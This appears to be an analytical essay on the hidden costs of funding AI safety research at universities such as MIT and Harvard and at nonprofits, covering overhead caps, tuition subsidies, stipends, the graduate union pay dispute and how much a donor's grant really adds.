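The universities spent about $21.3 billion of their own money on research they chose to fund and $1.9 billion on cost sharing. The other $7.1 billion, about 8 cents for each dollar of outside money, went to unrecovered indirect costs, which are overhead that no outside funder paid. Coefficient Giving's terms leave more unpaid per dollar. If overhead is calculated at the federal rate, MIT has to cover 27 cents for each dollar the foundation spends on a student and 47 cents for each dollar it spends on a postdoc.

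The universities' share was 14% in 1953 and 20% in 2000, according to *Research Funding @ US Universities* (Duraisamy, 2026). It was still 19.5% in 2010, by COGR's figures, so the recent rise happened after that. Duraisamy, a professor at the University of Michigan, writes that a PhD student in his group cost him $70,000 a year in 2013 and costs closer to $110,000 now. He says universities also spend their own money on other research expenses, including start-up packages and bridge funding for labs between grants.

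NCSES's *Higher Education Research and Development Survey* probably understates what universities contribute. Its instructions exclude estimated research time, so the salary of a professor who spends half the week on research may not appear. About 7% of institutions couldn't report start-up packages, bridge funding or seed funding in 2023, according to NCSES.

Universities also differ widely in how much of their research spending they report as their own money. Wigginton (2025) compares the universities of Michigan and Washington, which both have medical schools and very large federal grants. Michigan reports 35% and Washington 7%. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in bookkeeping, so a funder can't infer from it that Michigan would subsidize a student five times as generously as Washington would.

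### Who covers unpaid overhead

The university's central budget, the department or the professor may have to cover overhead that a foundation won't pay. In 2022, MIT promised more central funding for these costs to relieve its departments.

Harvard puts more of the burden on professors. Its *FAS and SEAS Policy on Assessments and Indirect Costs*, a pilot that began in November 2025, normally requires foundation grants to the Faculty of Arts and Sciences and the engineering school to include at least 15% for overhead. If the funder caps overhead below that, the professor must make up the difference. For a student with the same direct costs as the MIT student, a 10% cap would leave the professor to cover $4,152.

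The professor can charge some of their own academic-year salary to the grant, in which case the foundation pays the missing overhead in the form of salary. Otherwise, the professor can cover it with discretionary money or seek a waiver, which Harvard rarely grants.

Even the full federal rate may not cover all costs, because it caps administration at 26%. University of California's *Challenges to Full-Cost Recovery* cites a 2010 government report in which 83% of universities had administrative costs above the cap, with an average of 31%. If MIT were five points over the cap, it would lose another $2,651 a year on the student and $5,088 on the postdoc. These losses are small compared with those from a foundation's cap.

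### Teaching budgets, fellowships and forgone pay

Supervising one student takes perhaps 5% of a professor's year. For the median full professor, that time costs about $17,300 in pay and benefits, of which about $13,000 falls in the nine months when the university pays the salary. Undergraduate tuition and other teaching income help cover that salary, so they indirectly subsidize research.

Teaching budgets also pay students directly. If an MIT student works as a teaching assistant for one term, and the department covers four and a half months of pay and the grant's share of that term's tuition, the grant saves about $35,000. The student loses perhaps 20 hours of research time a week but probably keeps working on the thesis, so the funder gets part of a term's research without paying for it.

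Public fellowships can cover even more of the cost. The federal government committed $2.1 billion to science and engineering fellowships, traineeships and training grants in fiscal year 2024, which NCSES reports was 13.9% less than the year before. National Science Foundation fellowships don't cover full tuition at MIT, which has paid the rest since 2022.

Private donors gave MIT $95.0 million for graduate fellowships in fiscal year 2025, according to MIT's *Operating Financials*. That would pay for about 760 full one-year fellowships at 2026–27 prices, although some of the gifts may be endowments that pay out slowly.

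After the university, students probably bear the largest share of the hidden costs. The average starting salary in industry for MIT's class of 2024 was $126,438, according to the student newspaper The Tech (2024). A research assistant on $53,019 earns $73,419 less, or about $367,000 less over five years if the gap stays the same. The average covers graduates in every subject, and someone qualified for a PhD in AI could probably earn more.

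Forgone pay isn't spending, so it doesn't belong in total cost, and students get training and a good deal of freedom in return. But forgone pay affects who applies, because a student with savings or well-off parents can accept the stipend more easily than one who has to support a family. A funder that wants the best researchers may need to raise stipends even when it has plenty of applicants.

### How MIT pays for its tuition subsidy

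MIT has paid 55% of research assistants' tuition since July 2022, and its *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy Increase* implies that it paid 50% a year or so earlier. At 2026–27 prices, the extra five points save a grant $3,336 a year per student.

MIT's central budget used to pay most of this subsidy. Since fiscal year 2026, MIT has given each of its schools a block grant, a fixed sum based on what the subsidy cost in 2025. The block grants started 4% below the 2025 level and will shrink further through fiscal year 2028. Schools and departments have to make up the difference from their own graduate student funds, not from professors' grants.

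A 4% cut is only $1,468 of the $36,696 subsidy for one student. The change matters more when a professor wants to add a student. The central budget would once have covered most of the extra subsidy, but a fixed block grant apparently doesn't grow when a school hires more research assistants, so the school or department would have to pay the full $36,696 unless it had lost students elsewhere.

In May 2026, MIT's president, Kornbluth, said in *A message from President Kornbluth about funding and the talent pipeline* that new graduate enrollment for the coming year was down close to 20% from 2024, excluding the business school and one master's program that was still admitting students. Outside the business school, MIT could have about 500 fewer graduate students in total. If the number of research assistants falls faster than the block grants, the subsidy for each remaining assistant will rise.

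### Can MIT afford it?

In the letter *Next steps on financial pressures*, Chandrakasan, Nobles and other MIT leaders put the lasting gap in MIT's central budget at about $300 million a year. The Tech (2025) reported that the added costs would amount to more than a tenth of that budget. One cause is a rise in the federal tax on the endowment's investment returns, from 1.4% to 8% for fiscal year 2027. Another is lost research money. Kornbluth said that federally funded research on campus had fallen by more than 20% in a year, and that growth in research funded by other sponsors had only reduced the total decline to 10%.

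The graduate student union thinks MIT can easily afford to pay students more. In *MIT's financial records contradict its claims of austerity*, an op-ed in The Tech, union steward Zahmiria Johnson points out that MIT's net assets grew by 12.3% in fiscal year 2025, to $37.7 billion. She estimates that a 3% raise for all graduate workers would cost $7.7 million a year, or 0.15% of what MIT spends. A similar analysis by the union, *MIT can afford to give grad workers a living wage*, adds that most of the growth was in assets without donor restrictions.

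David Darmofal, a vice chancellor, had offered the union a one-year contract extension with an immediate 3% raise, but the union declined it (Darmofal (2026), *Update on GSU negotiations*). In a letter to The Tech replying to Johnson, he argued that MIT can't simply draw down the endowment, because state law requires it to preserve the fund's purchasing power and respect donors' conditions. He said research charged to federal grants had fallen 16%. MIT counts 45% of its campus revenue in fiscal year 2025 as unrestricted.

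The two sides also disagree about how much students need to live on. Using MIT's own calculator, Johnson calculates that the minimum stipend before the 2026 raise was 76% of a living wage. Darmofal says the calculator needs adjusting for students' housing, insurance and taxes, which lowers the living wage to about $46,500, less than the stipend.

A large rise in net assets doesn't increase what MIT can spend each year by the same amount, and the endowment tax is a new cost. But $7.7 million is less than 3% of the $300 million gap, so MIT could pay for a 3% raise if it cut something else. It could avoid cutting the tuition subsidy in the same way, since a 4% cut saves the central budget only about $1.5 million a year for every 1,000 research assistants.

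MIT's central budget doesn't normally pay research assistants' wages. The graduate student union, MIT GSU, asked MIT to fund the raises centrally so that they wouldn't come out of professors' grants. The union reports that MIT's negotiator asked why it cared where the money came from. Its summary of the final deal doesn't mention central funding. If grants pay for the 3.5% raise, it costs a professor $1,793 per student in the first year, and professors may hire fewer students.

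### Is tuition a real cost?

When MIT charges itself tuition for a research assistant, the money moves from one MIT budget to another. The tuition is a real cost only to the extent that the student uses teaching, space or staff time that MIT has to pay for, or takes a place from someone who would have paid.

MIT seems to charge tuition to grants partly to raise money. A report by MIT (2006) called this tuition an "important income stream" and recommended letting market forces regulate what a research assistant costs, while keeping the price competitive with other universities. A price set this way need not closely reflect what one student costs MIT.

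The table shows how much difference this makes for the MIT student. The first column counts tuition at full list price and assumes it covers supervision. The other two treat tuition as a transfer and count supervision separately. The last also assumes the student uses a spare desk and adds nothing to facilities costs.

| One MIT student, 2026–27 | Tuition is a full cost | Tuition is a transfer | Transfer, with a spare desk |
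|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $53,019 | $53,019 | $53,019 |
| Health insurance | $5,148 | $5,148 | $5,148 |
| Tuition | $89,775 | none | none |
| Supervision, 5% of a professor's year | in tuition | $17,294 | $17,294 |
| Indirect costs | $32,872 | $32,872 | $11,300 |
| Total cost | $180,814 | $108,333 | $86,761 |
| Paid by Coefficient Giving | $91,347 | $91,347 | $91,347 |
| Left for MIT to pay | $89,467 | $16,986 | none |

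In the last column, the foundation pays $4,586 more than the student costs. It pays too little overhead, but the $30,024 it pays in tuition more than covers the shortfall. Universities' complaints about a 10% cap are therefore weaker for students than for postdocs, who bring in no tuition.

The second and third columns seem closer to the truth for a student who has finished courses. That student mostly needs a supervisor, a desk and some administrative help, and MIT hardly needs to hire more teachers. A first-year student uses more, but adding one person to a lecture still costs little.

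The list price would be a better measure of the cost to MIT if MIT could sell the place to someone else. Kornbluth mentions master's-only programs as a possible source of income. If a PhD student takes the last place in an AI course from a master's student who would have paid, the lost tuition is a real cost to MIT. A PhD student who is only writing a thesis is much less likely to displace a paying student.

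The same problem affects the figures in the pay dispute. The op-ed cites $829 million a year in student support, including $638 million from MIT itself. It attributes $70 million of that total to fellowship stipends and $65 million to student employment, so the remaining 84% or so is probably tuition. Much of MIT's $638 million may therefore be income it chose not to collect.

### Who subsidizes a nonprofit?

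Researchers at a nonprofit often bear the largest cost missing from the research grant, by giving up higher pay elsewhere. A METR researcher who turned down the hypothetical $1.2 million equity grant from OpenAI would give up about $300,000 a year, roughly four times what the MIT student gives up. However, many nonprofit researchers don't have such an offer.

The lower salary doesn't always save the field money. If a researcher would have done equally useful safety work at OpenAI, the company would have paid for it, so hiring them at METR costs donors $607,000 and adds little. If they would also have given $100,000 a year of their OpenAI salary to safety groups, the field loses that donation too, which brings its cost to $707,000. The saving is clearer when the researcher would otherwise have taken a job unrelated to safety and donated nothing.

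AI companies can also donate computing and access to their models. A donation worth $100,000 at list prices may cost the company much less, and it saves the nonprofit $100,000 only if the nonprofit would otherwise have bought that much. The donation also makes the nonprofit depend on a company whose models it may be testing, and the access could be expensive to replace.

Other funders often pay to train the staff. Harvard's Kempner AI Fellows Program spends about $139,000 on a fellow's pay and benefits over two years, and a nonprofit that then hires the fellow gains from that spending. Grants pay about $445,000 in direct costs for five years of an MIT PhD student, or $44,500 per year of safety work if the graduate then works in the field for ten years.

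A donor deciding whether to fund the hiring of a trained researcher can ignore the cost of that training, because it has already been paid. But if nonprofits hire experienced researchers faster than universities and fellowships produce them, someone has to pay to train more. A foundation that funds both PhD students and nonprofits may be paying for the nonprofits' training costs through its PhD grants.

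Taxpayers contribute too. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax for each dollar given, a $607,000 gift costs the donor about $395,000, and the government covers the rest. Gifts to universities generally get the same tax treatment as gifts to nonprofits, so the deduction shouldn't affect the choice between them. It also makes no difference to a foundation whose donors took their deductions years ago.

### When is a subsidy a saving for the donor?

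A university's subsidy saves a safety donor money only to the extent that the university wouldn't have spent it on equally useful safety work. If half of a $20,000 subsidy would have gone to such work, the donor should count the grant as costing $10,000 more than its price. The university also needs room for another student, since otherwise the grant may only change which student it admits.

#### A student moved from another topic

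Suppose a third-year MIT student works on robot navigation, and a foundation offers $91,347 a year for a thesis on AI safety instead. MIT would have paid its share of tuition, insurance and building costs anyway, and none of that money would have supported safety research, so the foundation can treat it as free. This is true even if the department is full, because the student already has a place.

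Supervision may not be free. If the robotics professor stays on as supervisor, safety research also gains some of that professor's time, though the professor may know little about the subject. If the student moves to a safety professor's group, the student takes up time that professor would probably have spent on safety research anyway. Adding the $17,294 brings the effective cost to about $109,000.

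The foundation may not need to pay a student's full cost. If a public fellowship already covers the stipend and tuition, and the student can choose a topic, $20,000 for computing and travel might be enough. With 10% overhead, a year of safety research would then cost the foundation $22,000.

But the student might have switched to safety without any grant. If the chance of that is 50%, a foundation paying the full price spends about $183,000 for each extra year of safety research. That is slightly more than the student's total cost with tuition at the list price. So what the student would have done otherwise matters more to a funder than what MIT's tuition really costs.

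#### A student who would not otherwise have been admitted

On the figures above, MIT would lose about $17,000 a year on an additional student if it needed more space, and nothing if it had a spare desk. If a safety professor supervises the student, the $17,000 is mostly a cost to safety research, because supervision accounts for all of it.

The grant's effect depends on how many students the professor can take. If there is room for only one new student, the foundation's student replaces someone else. If that person would also have worked on safety, the grant produces no extra student, although it may free other money that the professor can spend on computing or a postdoc. If they would have worked on something else, safety gains a student and the other field loses one, which a donor who cares only about safety would still count as a gain.

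MIT probably has more room than usual in 2026–27. Kornbluth says that uncertain funding has made departments cautious about admitting students, and that several senior professors are cutting students and postdocs. In those groups, a grant could well pay for someone who wouldn't otherwise be there. But enrollment has fallen across most of MIT, and unfilled places in other departments, such as chemistry, don't give an AI safety professor more time.

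The gain to the field also depends on the applicant's other options. Someone MIT turned away might have studied AI safety at Berkeley or taken a job at FAR.AI, in which case the field gains only the difference in value between that and a place at MIT.

Before funding a new student, a foundation could ask the professor whether they turned away a strong applicant last year, and why. If the professor lacked money, funding another student is probably a good use of the grant. If they lacked time, a postdoc who can share the supervision might do more to expand the group.
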